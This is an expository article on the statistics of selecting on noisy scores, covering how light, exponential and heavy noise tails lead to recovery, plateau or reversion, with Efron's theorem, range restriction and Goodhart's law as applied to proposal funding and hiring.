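# How the tails of value and noise decide what selection on a noisy score recovers

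## Selecting on a noisy score, and the vocabulary of tails

Selection on a noisy score means keeping the items that rate highest on an imperfect measure of what one wants. For example, a foundation might fund the few best-rated of a thousand proposals, or an employer might hire on test results. Because ratings contain error, the winners' high scores usually reflect both true worth and luck. A stricter cut-off always raises the scores of the survivors, but whether it also raises their true worth depends mostly on the tails of the distributions of value and error, which describe how quickly very large values and very large errors become rare.

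Statisticians first met a mild form of the problem in the 1880s, when Francis Galton noticed that the children of very tall parents are on average less tall than their parents. Statisticians now call this regression to the mean. Later, Bayesian statisticians asked what to conclude when an observation clashes with prior expectations. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace that work to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and Dennis Lindley in 1968, and then to Philip Dawid, who in 1973 found conditions on the tails under which an extreme observation loses all influence. Economists and management scholars have asked a similar question about successful firms and investors, whose records may owe more to luck than to skill.

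Since 2023 the question has come up again in research on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the adage from Charles Goodhart's remark on monetary economics, through Keith Hoskin's rewording, to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) link the law to the tails of the error.

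### The model

Let $V$ be the true value of an item, which nobody can observe directly, and let $X$ be the error in its score, or noise. The score is their sum:

$$U = V + X.$$

In the foundation's case, $V$ is the good a proposal would do, $X$ is the reviewer's error and $U$ is the rating. In the model, $V$ and $X$ are independent, which means that reviewers make errors of the same size, equally often, on excellent and poor proposals. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the same equation for research papers, strategic plans and the weights of a neural network. Kwa and colleagues use it for the learned reward used to train language models.

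The average value of proposals that score exactly $t$ can differ from the average value of those that score $t$ or more. Keeping every proposal that scores $t$ or more is called threshold selection. Suppose proposals are worth 0 or 2, the reviewer's error is 0 or 3, and all four combinations are equally likely. A proposal that scores exactly 3 must be worth 0 and have an error of 3. Funding every proposal that scores 3 or more also includes those that score 5, which are worth 2 each, so the average value of the funded proposals is 1.

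The selection fraction is the share of the population kept. It can be measured in bits, where keeping one item in $2^b$ is $b$ bits of selection, so keeping one in a thousand is about 10 bits and one in a million about 20. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot their results on this scale.

Taking the best of $n$ items is slightly less strict than applying a threshold at the top $1/n$. On average, the winner sits at the top $1/(n+1)$ of the population, while a random item above the threshold sits at the top $1/(2n)$. The gap is about a factor of two, or one bit, which rarely matters in the limit of extreme selection.

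### Two weighted averages

Write $f_V$ and $f_X$ for the probability densities of value and noise. An item of value $v$ scores exactly $t$ only if the noise supplies the missing $t-v$, so Bayes' rule gives

$$E[V \mid U=t] = \frac{\int v\, f_V(v)\, f_X(t-v)\, dv}{\int f_V(v)\, f_X(t-v)\, dv}.$$

For threshold selection the noise has to supply at least $t-v$. The noise density gives way to the noise's tail function, the probability that $X$ reaches a given level:

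$$E[V \mid U\ge t] = \frac{\int v\, f_V(v)\, \Pr(X\ge t-v)\, dv}{\int f_V(v)\, \Pr(X\ge t-v)\, dv}.$$

Both are averages of $v$, and without the noise term each would equal the population average of $V$. The noise term gives some values more weight and others less, and its shape determines how strongly a high score indicates high value. If an error of 8 is far more likely than an error of 10, an item worth 2 has a far better chance of passing a cut-off at 10 than an item worth 0. If the two errors are about equally likely, passing the cut-off is only weak evidence of higher value.

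The first formula is older than the work on Goodhart's law. To a Bayesian, $V$ is an unknown quantity with a prior distribution, and $U$ is one noisy measurement of it. O'Hagan and Pericchi start their review, *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, from this case. The second formula follows from the first by averaging over all scores at or above the cut-off. So if $E[V \mid U=t]$ approaches a limit as $t$ grows, $E[V \mid U\ge t]$ approaches the same limit.

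### How fast a tail falls

The exponential distribution, whose tail function is $e^{-bt}$ for some positive rate $b$, is the dividing line between kinds of tail. Nair, Wierman and Zwart acknowledge in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails* that this choice may look arbitrary at first, but they defend it because distributions on either side behave differently and need different mathematics. The table defines each class and gives one example, with its chances of exceeding 10 and 100.

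| Class | What the tail function does | Example | Above 10 | Above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | falls faster than every exponential | standard normal | $8\times10^{-24}$ | about $10^{-2174}$ |
| Exponential-tailed | falls like $e^{-bt}$ for some $b$ | exponential with mean 1 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ | $4\times10^{-44}$ |
| Heavy-tailed | falls more slowly than every exponential | a prize of $2^k$ with probability $2^{-k}$ | 0.125 | 0.016 |
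| Long-tailed | $\Pr(X>t+c)/\Pr(X>t)$ tends to 1 for every fixed $c$ | Weibull with tail $e^{-\sqrt{t}}$ | 0.042 | $4.5\times10^{-5}$ |
| Subexponential | long-tailed, and $\Pr(X_1+X_2>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ tends to 2 | lognormal ($e$ to the power of a standard normal) | 0.011 | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| Power-law, exponent $\alpha$ | falls like $t^{-\alpha}$ | Pareto with tail $t^{-2}$ from 1 upwards | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

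Every power-law tail is subexponential, every subexponential tail is long-tailed, and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. The doubling prize is heavy-tailed but not long-tailed. Its tail halves abruptly at each power of two, however far out one goes, so the ratio in the long-tailed definition never settles at 1. But Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, expect every heavy-tailed distribution that one is likely to meet in practice to be subexponential.

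In the subexponential row, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent copies of $X$. The chance that at least one of them exceeds a high level is about twice the chance that $X$ does. A limit of 2 therefore means that a large sum almost always contains one large term, which Foss and colleagues call the principle of a single big jump.

All these definitions describe what happens beyond some value, and that value can be large. In the table, the lognormal is less likely than the Weibull to exceed 100 but more than a hundred times as likely to exceed 1,000. For power laws, a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

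Authors define "heavy-tailed" and "light-tailed" differently. Foss and colleagues, like Nair and colleagues, count the exponential as light-tailed. Andrade and O'Hagan reserve "heavy" for power-law behaviour, which makes the lognormal light-tailed. For selection, it is useful to put the exponential in its own class, because exponential noise has an effect that neither normal nor power-law noise has.

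The hazard rate makes this visible. It is the density divided by the tail function,

$$r(x) = \frac{f_X(x)}{\Pr(X\ge x)},$$

and it measures how fast the tail is running out at $x$. For a standard normal variable it grows roughly like $x$ itself. For an exponential it is the constant $b$, and for a Pareto variable it is $\alpha/x$, which sinks to zero. Foss and colleagues note that a hazard rate tending to zero makes a distribution heavy-tailed, while one that stays above some positive number rules this out.

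In the threshold formula, the weight on value $v$ is $\Pr(X\ge t-v)$, and the derivative of its logarithm with respect to $v$ is $r(t-v)$. So the hazard rate at $t-v$, the noise an item needs to reach the cut-off, is the proportional increase in its chance of passing per extra unit of true value. As the cut-off rises, this advantage grows under normal noise, stays constant under exponential noise, and shrinks toward zero under power-law noise.

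### Recovery, plateau and reversion

Suppose half of all proposals are worth 0 and half are worth 2, so that the population average is 1. The formula then has only two weights, $\Pr(X\ge t)$ for the worthless proposals and $\Pr(X\ge t-2)$ for the good ones. With the standard normal, the exponential and the Pareto from the table above as noise, the expected true value of the survivors is as follows.

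| Cut-off $t$ | Normal noise | Exponential noise | Power-law noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.997 | 1.762 | 1.600 |
| 10 | 2.000 | 1.762 | 1.220 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 1.762 | 1.020 |

(Exponential and Pareto errors are never negative, so these reviewers are generous on average. That makes no difference: adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking alone.)

As the cut-off gets stricter, normal noise gives recovery, in which the expected true value of the selected proposals rises towards the top of the range of $V$, or without limit if $V$ has no upper bound. Exponential noise gives a plateau, in which the expected true value levels off at a finite value above the population average. Power-law noise gives reversion, in which the expected true value falls back to the population average, even though a looser cut-off selected better proposals.

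Only the noise distribution changes between the columns of this example. When $V$ also has a long tail, the result can also depend on how the two tails compare. Kwa and colleagues prove recovery when the noise has a sufficiently light tail, whatever the tail of $V$. They prove reversion when the noise is subexponential and its tail is heavier than that of $V$ by a wide enough margin.

The literature on Goodhart's law classifies the cases differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang look at the correlation between score and true value among the survivors, and call the law weak when this correlation falls to zero and strong when it turns negative. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses the same two names, adds "benign" for the case where the goal has the heavier tail, and describes the weak regime as one in which optimisation becomes useless. This description is too pessimistic for normal noise. El-Mhamdi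 and Hoang prove that when value and noise are both normal, the correlation goes to zero but the expected true value keeps rising without limit. This is possible because the correlation measures how well the score ranks the survivors against one another, not how they compare with the population they came from.

### Why the average is a floor

With independent noise, threshold selection can fail to help, but it cannot leave the expected value below the population average. The proof takes two lines. Let $w(v)=\Pr(X\ge t-v)$ be the chance that an item of value $v$ passes the cut-off, and let $V'$ be an independent copy of $V$. Since $w$ never decreases as $v$ rises,

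$$(V-V')\,(w(V)-w(V')) \ge 0, \quad\text{and taking expectations,}\quad E[V\,w(V)] \ge E[V]\,E[w(V)].$$

Dividing by $E[w(V)]$ turns the left side into the threshold formula, so

$$E[V \mid U\ge t] \ge E[V].$$

The argument needs only a finite average for $V$ and a cut-off that some items pass. It does not carry over to items with one exact score, as the example of the worthless proposal rated 3 showed. It also leaves out the resources spent on selecting, which bring no gain under reversion.

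Independence carries most of the load here, and Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors seem to violate it. Unbiased noise is not enough to replace it. In one of their examples, $V$ is standard normal and the score contains normal noise of variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, but no error at all otherwise. This scheme is more accurate than adding the same noise everywhere, and it destroys recovery, because almost every extreme score now belongs to a middling item with a large error. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected value as 0. The weights in the threshold formula put it at 1, the upper edge of the noisy band, but it is finite either way.)

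El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier power-law tail for items of lower true value. As the selection threshold rises, the selected items come increasingly from the worst ones, and their expected true value falls towards minus infinity.

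## Normal value and normal noise: a fixed share of the score is real

When true value and noise are independent and both normal, a short calculation gives the expected true value at every score, and the answer is a straight line. Suppose that both average zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_X$. Among items that score exactly $t$, the probability density of true value $v$ is then proportional to

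$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\sigma_V^2}-\frac{(t-v)^2}{2\sigma_X^2}\right).$$

As a function of $v$, this is another normal curve. Completing the square in the exponent gives its mean and variance:

$$E[V\mid U=t]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(V\mid U=t)=\frac{\sigma_V^2\,\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}.$$

The fraction in front of $t$ is the share of the score's variance that comes from true value. If value and noise have equal variances, the share is one half, so a proposal that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3, and the other 3 points are luck. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of value, it has four times the variance. The share is then one fifth, and the same proposal has an expected value of 1.2. (When the averages are not zero, the share applies to the distance between the score and the average score.)

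The share is the same at every score. If value and noise have equal variances, the foundation should halve every rating, whether it is 2 or 10, even if its reviewers are right on average about each proposal. A higher score always means a higher expected value, and a theorem of Bradley Efron extends this property to a wider class of distributions.

For threshold selection, the same share applies to the average score of everything above the cut-off. Write $\sigma_U=\sqrt{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}$ for the standard deviation of the score and $h$ for the hazard rate of a standard normal variable. Then

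$$E[V\mid U\ge t]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_U^2}\,E[U\mid U\ge t]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_U}\,h\!\left(\frac{t}{\sigma_U}\right).$$

If value and noise both have a standard deviation of 1, proposals that score 6 or more have an average score of 6.30 and an expected value of 3.15. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 instead, the average score is 6.69 and the expected value is 1.34. At high cut-offs $h(z)$ is only slightly larger than $z$, so the threshold formula and the exact-score formula give nearly the same expected value.

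A foundation that funds only the best-rated of $n$ proposals needs a third version. H. A. David and Janos Galambos worked it out, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) restates their result. Let $\rho=\sigma_V/\sigma_U$ be the correlation between score and value in the whole population, so that $\rho^2$ is the share, and let $m_n$ be the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. The winner's expected value is

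$$\rho\,\sigma_V\,m_n.$$

A judge who could see true value directly would gain $\sigma_V m_n$. Noise therefore reduces the gain by the same proportion however many proposals the foundation screens. With equal variances, $\rho$ is 0.71, so the foundation gains 71% of what the perfect judge does, although only half of each score is real. The figure is higher than half because noise also spreads out the scores, so the top score is further from the average than the top value is.

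According to *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, $m_n$ is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.85 for 10,000 and 6.45 for ten billion. It never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, so returns diminish. If value and noise each have variance 1, going from 100 proposals to 10,000 doubles the bits of selection and raises the winner's expected value from 1.77 to 2.72. The expected value has no ceiling as the number of proposals grows, so this is a case of recovery.

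### Why value and luck share a high score

A proposal could score 6 through value alone, noise alone, or some of each. If value and noise are both normal, a mix is by far the most likely, because the logarithm of a normal density falls with the square of the deviation from the mean. With both standard deviations at 1, a deviation of $x$ lowers the log density by $x^2/2$. A value of 6 with no noise lowers it by 18, as does a noise of 6 with no value. A value of 3 with a noise of 3 lowers it by $4.5+4.5=9$, so this combination is $e^9$, or about 8,000, times as likely as either extreme.

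Each further unit of deviation from a normal distribution's mean lowers the log density by more than the one before. In an example from *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, fewer than 1% of normal draws at least four standard deviations above the mean reach five. The most likely way to reach a high score is therefore a split between value and noise at which a little more of either would lower the log density equally. The log density falls at a rate of $v/\sigma_V^2$ for value and $x/\sigma_X^2$ for noise, so the rates are equal when value and noise divide the score in proportion to their variances. If value has standard deviation 1 and noise has standard deviation 2, a score of 6 splits into 1.2 of value and 4.8 of noise. This split lowers the log density by 3.6 from its peak, compared with 4.5 for noise alone and 18 for value alone.

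This is the most likely split. Individual proposals vary around it by the same amount at every score, because the variance doesn't depend on $t$. If value and noise each have variance 1, the standard deviation of true value among proposals with the same score is 0.71. A proposal that scores 2 has an expected value of 1 and about an 8% chance of being worse than average. For a proposal that scores 6, that chance is about one in 90,000.

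### Value rises while the correlation disappears

After strict selection, the score is almost useless for telling the better survivors from the worse ones. Psychologists who study hiring tests call this range restriction. Dunbar and Linn (1991) calculated it in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* for a normally distributed test whose correlation with later performance is 0.50 among all applicants, which corresponds to a share of one quarter. The first three columns below are theirs, and the last follows from the threshold formula.

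| Share of applicants kept | Standard deviation of score among those kept | Correlation of score with performance among those kept | Their expected performance, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.03 |

The correlation falls because it depends only on differences among the survivors. As the cut-off rises, their scores bunch together just above it, while the spread of true value around its expected level stays the same. Differences in score therefore become smaller relative to differences in luck. Meanwhile, the group as a whole moves further above the population.

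In symbols, let $k$ be the variance of the score among the selected as a fraction of its original variance, and let $\varepsilon=\sigma_X/\sigma_V$. The squared correlation among the selected is $k/(k+\varepsilon^2)$, which goes to zero with $k$. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove how fast this happens. Let $\alpha$ be the selection fraction and write $L=2\ln(1/\alpha)$. For small $\alpha$, the correlation among the selected behaves like

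$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\sqrt{L-\ln(2\pi L)}}.$$

The square root is approximately the cut-off, measured in standard deviations of the score, and it grows very slowly as selection tightens. With equal variances, the correlation starts at 0.71. By the formula, it is 0.21 when one item in a million survives and still 0.11 when one in $10^{18}$ does.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a "very weak" Goodhart's law. Their rule of thumb is that the score remains a good guide as long as $\alpha$ is larger than about $\exp(-1/(2\varepsilon^2))$. If the noise has a tenth of the standard deviation of value, that limit is one item in $5\times10^{21}$, and even there the correlation is about 0.7. With equal standard deviations the limit is 61%, so almost any selection lowers the correlation noticeably. Reaching the limit is not a reason to stop selecting, because the expected value keeps rising as $\alpha$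 falls below it.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Adrien Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination of a vanishing correlation and a goal that still goes to its maximum "benign". *Take Goodhart Seriously* uses the word in a different sense. Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow value and noise to be jointly normal with covariance $c$. If value has the larger variance, the expected value above a high cut-off $t$ is then approximately $t\,(\sigma_V^2+c)/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2+2c)$.

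The falling correlation is easy to misread when outcome data exist only for the people selected. An employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so the correlation among those hired may be the only one available. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, credit the psychologist Cyril Burt with exposing the "time-honoured fallacy" of judging an examination by how well it ranks the people it was used to admit. They found that research on medical admissions still often reports such correlations without correction, which makes useful tests look poor.

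The error can reverse a comparison between two tests. In Dunbar and Linn's example, the test used for hiring has a correlation of 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and a second test has a correlation of 0.45. If the employer hires 60% of applicants or fewer, the second test has the higher correlation among those hired, because hiring narrows the range of its scores less. When the employer hires 5%, the correlations are 0.30 for the second test and 0.21 for the hiring test.

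Selection also makes value and luck negatively correlated among the survivors, even though they are independent in the population, because an item with little luck needs high value to pass and an item with little value needs a lot of luck. *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?* (2019) discusses this effect in graduate admissions, where students with low test scores tend to get in because of their research experience or recommendation letters. If a committee gives equal weight to two independent, normally distributed qualities and admits everyone with an above-average total, the correlation between them among admitted students is $-1/(\pi-1)$, or −0.47. The same figure holds for value and noise of equal variance when the foundation keeps the top half of its proposals.

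Karl Pearson published a correction for range restriction in 1903. It requires the standard deviation of the score among all applicants, and it assumes that expected performance changes linearly with the score and that the spread around that line is the same at every score. Both assumptions hold exactly in the normal case. When Dunbar and Linn simulated 5,000 applicants with a true correlation of 0.60, the correlation in the top half was 0.398, and the correction raised it to 0.577.

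### Why the tails come apart

Even a good score rarely puts the single best item first. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, observed that the players with the fastest recorded tennis serves are not the best players of their time, and that thousands of American men taller than the average NBA player do not play in the NBA. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* gives the example of grip and arm strength, where the person with the strongest arm has a very strong grip, but a couple of others have a stronger one.

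Lewis explains the pattern by how many people there are at each level. He thinks trade-offs at the extremes, such as very tall players lacking agility, are common but unnecessary to explain it, since the pattern also appears when the factors are independent and more of each is always better. Suppose value and noise are normally distributed with equal standard deviations, and ten proposals in a population of about 300,000 have values more than four standard deviations above average. Over 400 others have values between three and four. About one proposal in 44 has luck of two standard deviations or more, so probably none of the top ten do, but about nine of the larger group do. Those nine will outscore a typical member of the top ten. The best proposal in this population has a value of around 4.6 standard deviations, while the one with the highest score has an expected value of about 3.3.

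A scatter plot shows the same thing. With score on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical, a normal population forms an elliptical cloud. The point with the highest score, at the far right of the ellipse, is different from the point with the highest value, at the top, unless the correlation is perfect. The line of expected value at each score passes through the rightmost point, so it is flatter than the ellipse's long axis, which is easily mistaken for it.

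Lewis also gives a numerical example, in which a score four standard deviations above average predicts an outcome only two above. (He attaches this to an $R^2$ of 0.5. It is correct for a correlation of 0.5, which accounts for a quarter of the variance rather than half.)

The chance that the top scorer also has the highest value depends on the number of candidates and on the correlation $\rho$ between score and value. For two candidates, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives this chance as $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is three quarters when value and noise have equal variances. The chance falls as the number of candidates grows. In the same page's simulations, a 50% chance requires a correlation of about 0.78 with 10 candidates and 0.91 with 100.

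The page also states that the top scorer's chance of being the best candidate approaches $1/n$, the rate for a blind pick, but its own figures suggest that the score keeps an advantage. At a correlation of 0.25, the top scorer is the best of two candidates 58% of the time, 1.16 times the blind rate. With 20 candidates, it is the best 11.1% of the time, 2.2 times the blind rate. For correlated normal variables, this ratio keeps growing as candidates are added, even though the chance shrinks to zero.

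When selection misses the best item, it usually still picks one that is nearly as good. With 100 candidates and a correlation of 0.91, the top scorer is the best candidate only half the time, but its expected value is 2.28 standard deviations above average, 91% of the best candidate's 2.51. A foundation will therefore be disappointed far more often if it asks whether it found the very best proposal than if it asks how good its choice was.

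It also could not do better by passing over the winner. Some lower-rated proposal is probably better, but it cannot tell which from the ratings, and every other proposal has a lower expected value. Lewis reaches the same conclusion about charities, that the one with the best estimate remains the best bet. He suggests, though, that donors might spread their money sooner than they otherwise would, as extra donations to the leading charity begin to achieve less.

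## Log-concave distributions: when a higher score always means a higher expected value

When value and noise are both normal, the expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. With other distributions, it can fall as the score rises. In the earlier example with errors of 0 or 3, a proposal that scores 2 must be worth 2, but one that scores 3 must be worth nothing. In 1965 Bradley Efron showed that this can't happen if value and noise both have log-concave densities.

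A density $f$ is log-concave if $f=e^{-\varphi}$ for some convex function $\varphi$, which means that the slope of $\log f$ never increases as $x$ increases. For a normal density this slope is $-x/\sigma^2$, which decreases as $x$ increases. For a Pareto density it is $-(\alpha+1)/x$, which increases towards zero, so the Pareto is not log-concave.

Efron's theorem covers more than the expected value. Suppose that $V$ and $X$ are independent and log-concave, and let $\Phi(v,x)$ be any function that never decreases when $v$ or $x$ increases. Then

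$$E[\Phi(V,X)\mid V+X=t]\quad\text{never decreases in } t.$$

Choosing $\Phi(v,x)=v$ gives the expected true value. If $\Phi$ is 1 when $v$ exceeds some level $c$ and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the probability that a proposal is worth more than $c$. The theorem applies for every $c$, so a higher score shifts the whole distribution of true value upward, which economists call first-order stochastic dominance.

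### A proof in two steps

Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, give a short proof for functions of one variable. Let $\psi$ be a function that never decreases, and write $\varphi_X=-\log f_X$. Putting $\psi(v)$ in place of the factor $v$ in the exact-score formula gives $E[\psi(V)\mid U=t]$ as a ratio of two integrals. The score $t$ appears only inside $f_X$, and differentiating $f_X(t-v)$ with respect to $t$ multiplies it by $-\varphi_X'(t-v)$. The quotient rule then gives

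$$\frac{d}{dt}E[\psi(V)\mid U=t]=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\psi(V),\,\varphi_X'(X)\mid U=t\big).$$

It remains to show that this covariance is never positive. Take two independent items, $(V,X)$ and $(V',X')$, that both score $t$. Whichever has more value has less noise. Since $\psi$ and $\varphi_X'$ never decrease,

$$\big(\psi(V)-\psi(V')\big)\big(\varphi_X'(X)-\varphi_X'(X')\big)\le 0.$$

The expectation of the left side is twice the covariance, which completes the step. (The derivative requires a smooth noise density. Saumard and Wellner handle the others by approximating them with smooth ones.)

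When the noise is normal, $\varphi_X'(x)=x/\sigma_X^2$, so the slope of the expected true value at score $t$ is $\mathrm{Var}(V\mid U=t)/\sigma_X^2$ for any distribution of $V$. If $V$ is also normal, this slope equals the share of the score's variance that comes from $V$, which agrees with the standard result for normal variables.

Swapping the roles of $V$ and $X$ gives the same result for luck: if $V$ is log-concave, $E[\psi(X)\mid U=t]$ never decreases.

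The second step extends this to functions of both variables. Saumard and Wellner (2017), in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on $\mathbb{R}^2$*, use quantiles for it. Rank all the items that score $t$ from the lowest true value to the highest. Because value and luck add up to $t$, this also ranks them from the most luck to the least. The item a fraction $u$ of the way up the ranking therefore has the $u$-quantile of value, $v_u(t)$, and the $(1-u)$-quantile of luck, $x_{1-u}(t)$. By the first step, neither quantile decreases as $t$ rises, so neither does $\Phi(v_u(t),x_{1-u}(t))$. Averaging over all $u$ gives Efron's theorem. (The formula printed in the paper pairs the $u$-quantile of value with the $u$-quantile of luck. Those do not generally add up to $t$, but reversing one of them repairs the argument.)

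The theorem also holds for a sum of $m$ independent log-concave variables. The proof adds the variables one at a time, which works because a sum of independent log-concave variables is itself log-concave. So if a proposal's value has several independent parts and several reviewers contribute errors, the expected size of each part rises with the total. For whole-number variables, such as counts of correct answers, the log-concavity condition is $p_x^2\ge p_{x-1}\,p_{x+1}$, where $p_x$ is the probability of $x$.

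### Log-concave noise is enough on its own

The first step of the proof does not depend on the density of $V$, so if the noise is log-concave, the expected true value never falls as the score rises, even if $V$ is lumpy or heavy-tailed.

The reason is easier to see without derivatives. Compare the items at two scores, $s<t$. Moving from $s$ to $t$ multiplies the relative weight of each value $v$ by

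$$\frac{f_X(t-v)}{f_X(s-v)},$$

because the density of $V$ cancels. The logarithm of this ratio changes with $v$ at the rate $\varphi_X'(t-v)-\varphi_X'(s-v)$, which cannot be negative when $\varphi_X$ is convex. The higher score therefore shifts weight towards higher values. The inequality that made the population average a floor for threshold selection then shows that the expected value at $t$ is at least as high as at $s$. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property, and a noise density has it exactly when it is log-concave.

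If only $V$ is log-concave, a higher score always means more expected luck, but it may mean less expected value.

If value and noise are both log-concave, expected value and expected luck both rise with the score. Because they add up to the score, neither can rise faster than it does, so the slope of expected value lies between 0 and 1. If value is not log-concave, the slope can be much steeper. Suppose half of all proposals are worth 0 and half are worth 6, with standard normal noise. A proposal that scores 2.5 has an expected value of 0.28, and one that scores 3.5 has an expected value of 5.72. One extra point of score adds more than five points of expected value, while expected luck drops from 2.22 to −2.22.

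A related property is that the expected value lies between the population average and the score. Chambers and Healy study this property in *Updating Toward the Signal*. It holds if value and noise have symmetric, single-peaked densities centred on their averages, or on zero for noise without an average. Heavy-tailed noise can meet this condition. A very high score may then imply a lower expected value than a moderately high score does, but never a lower one than an average score does. Vaeth (2025) shows that if value is symmetric and log-concave and the noise is symmetric and single-peaked, less precise scores always pull the expected value closer to the population average. Increasing the variance of normal noise has the same effect.

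### Thresholds need only an increasing hazard rate

For threshold selection, the noise's tail function takes the place of its density. The ratio that matters is now

$$\frac{\Pr(X\ge t-v)}{\Pr(X\ge s-v)},$$

and its logarithm changes with $v$ at the rate $r(t-v)-r(s-v)$, where $r$ is the hazard rate. If the hazard rate never decreases, raising the cut-off never lowers the expected value of the survivors, for any distribution of $V$. This is the same as requiring a log-concave tail function, because the hazard rate is minus the slope of the log tail function.

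Every log-concave density meets this condition. One over the hazard rate is $\int_0^\infty f_X(x+y)/f_X(x)\,dy$, and under log-concavity each ratio in the integral shrinks or stays the same as $x$ grows. The reverse is false. Suppose the error lies between 0 and 1 and has the tail function $\sqrt{1-x}$, so that large errors are more common than small ones. Its hazard rate always increases, but its density is not log-concave. If half of all proposals are worth 0 and half are worth 0.5, the two kinds of selection give opposite results:

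| Score or cut-off | Expected value at exactly this score | Expected value at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.36 |

A score of exactly 0.9 implies a lower expected value than a score of 0.6, because errors of 0.9 are so common. But every proposal that scores above 1 must be worth 0.5, and raising the cut-off increases their share of the proposals that pass.

A foundation might publish grades that each cover a range of scores, instead of the scores themselves. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that the strict monotone likelihood ratio property is enough for this case too, so one range is better news than another if neither of its ends is lower and at least one is higher.

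The next table sorts some common noise distributions by the two conditions. Most of the log-concave examples come from the 2014 review by Saumard and Wellner.

| Noise | Log-concave density | Hazard rate never falls |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, logistic, Laplace, uniform | yes | yes |
| Exponential | yes (the log density is a straight line) | yes (constant) |
| Gamma or Weibull, shape 1 or more | yes | yes |
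| Gamma or Weibull, shape below 1 | no | no |
| Beta, both parameters 1 or more | yes | yes |
| Tail function $\sqrt{1-x}$ on 0 to 1 | no | yes |
| Lognormal | no | no (rises, then falls) |
| Pareto | no | no |
| Cauchy and other Student's $t$ | no | no (rises, then falls) |

No heavy-tailed distribution can be log-concave, because the tails of a log-concave density fall at least exponentially fast. But a light tail doesn't make a distribution log-concave. Noise that is usually small and occasionally large can have a Gaussian tail and still fail both conditions.

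### When the noise is not log-concave

Efron's condition on the noise is as weak as it can be if the guarantee has to hold for every distribution of $V$. Milgrom's argument for this needs only two possible values. If the noise density is not log-concave, there are scores $s<t$ and values $v<v'$ for which

$$\frac{f_X(t-v')}{f_X(t-v)}<\frac{f_X(s-v')}{f_X(s-v)}.$$

Suppose half of all proposals are worth $v$ and half are worth $v'$. The two sides of the inequality are then the odds that a proposal is worth $v'$ given a score of $t$ and given a score of $s$, so the higher score implies a lower expected value.

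Cauchy noise, whose density is $1/(\pi(1+x^2))$, shows the size of the effect. If half of all proposals are worth 0 and half are worth 2, the odds that a proposal scoring $t$ is a good one are $(1+t^2)/(1+(t-2)^2)$, which gives

$$E[V\mid U=t]=\frac{t^2+1}{t^2-2t+3}.$$

| Score or cut-off $t$ | Expected value at exactly $t$ | Expected value at or above $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
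| 3 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 1.31 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

The expected value at an exact score peaks at 1.71, when the score is about 2.4. The best cut-off for threshold selection is about 1.7. Under Cauchy noise, errors of 8 and 10 are both rare, but an error of 8 is only about one and a half times as likely as an error of 10, so a score of 10 is weak evidence of which kind of proposal produced it.

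A foundation with such reviewers should prefer a proposal rated 3 to one rated 10. In *Better may be worse*, Mattsson, Voorneveld and Weibull (2004) study the general problem of picking one of several options after seeing a noisy signal of each. They find that picking the option with the highest signal is the best rule if a version of the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, and that this condition is also "essentially necessary".

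The Cauchy reversal can hold over a whole range of scores. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, considers noise whose log density is convex beyond some point $x^*$ and a true value that cannot exceed $b$. Above a score of $b+x^*$, a higher score never raises the expected value, and lowers it if the convexity is strict. For the Cauchy, $x^*$ is 1, so if proposals are worth at most 2, every increase in score beyond 3 lowers the expected value.

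Milgrom's result starts from noise that is not log-concave and finds a distribution of $V$ for which a higher score can mean a lower expected value. Chambers and Healy (2011), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity for any bounded prior*, start from the distribution of $V$ instead. They show that for every distribution that varies within finite limits, some noise produces the same reversal.

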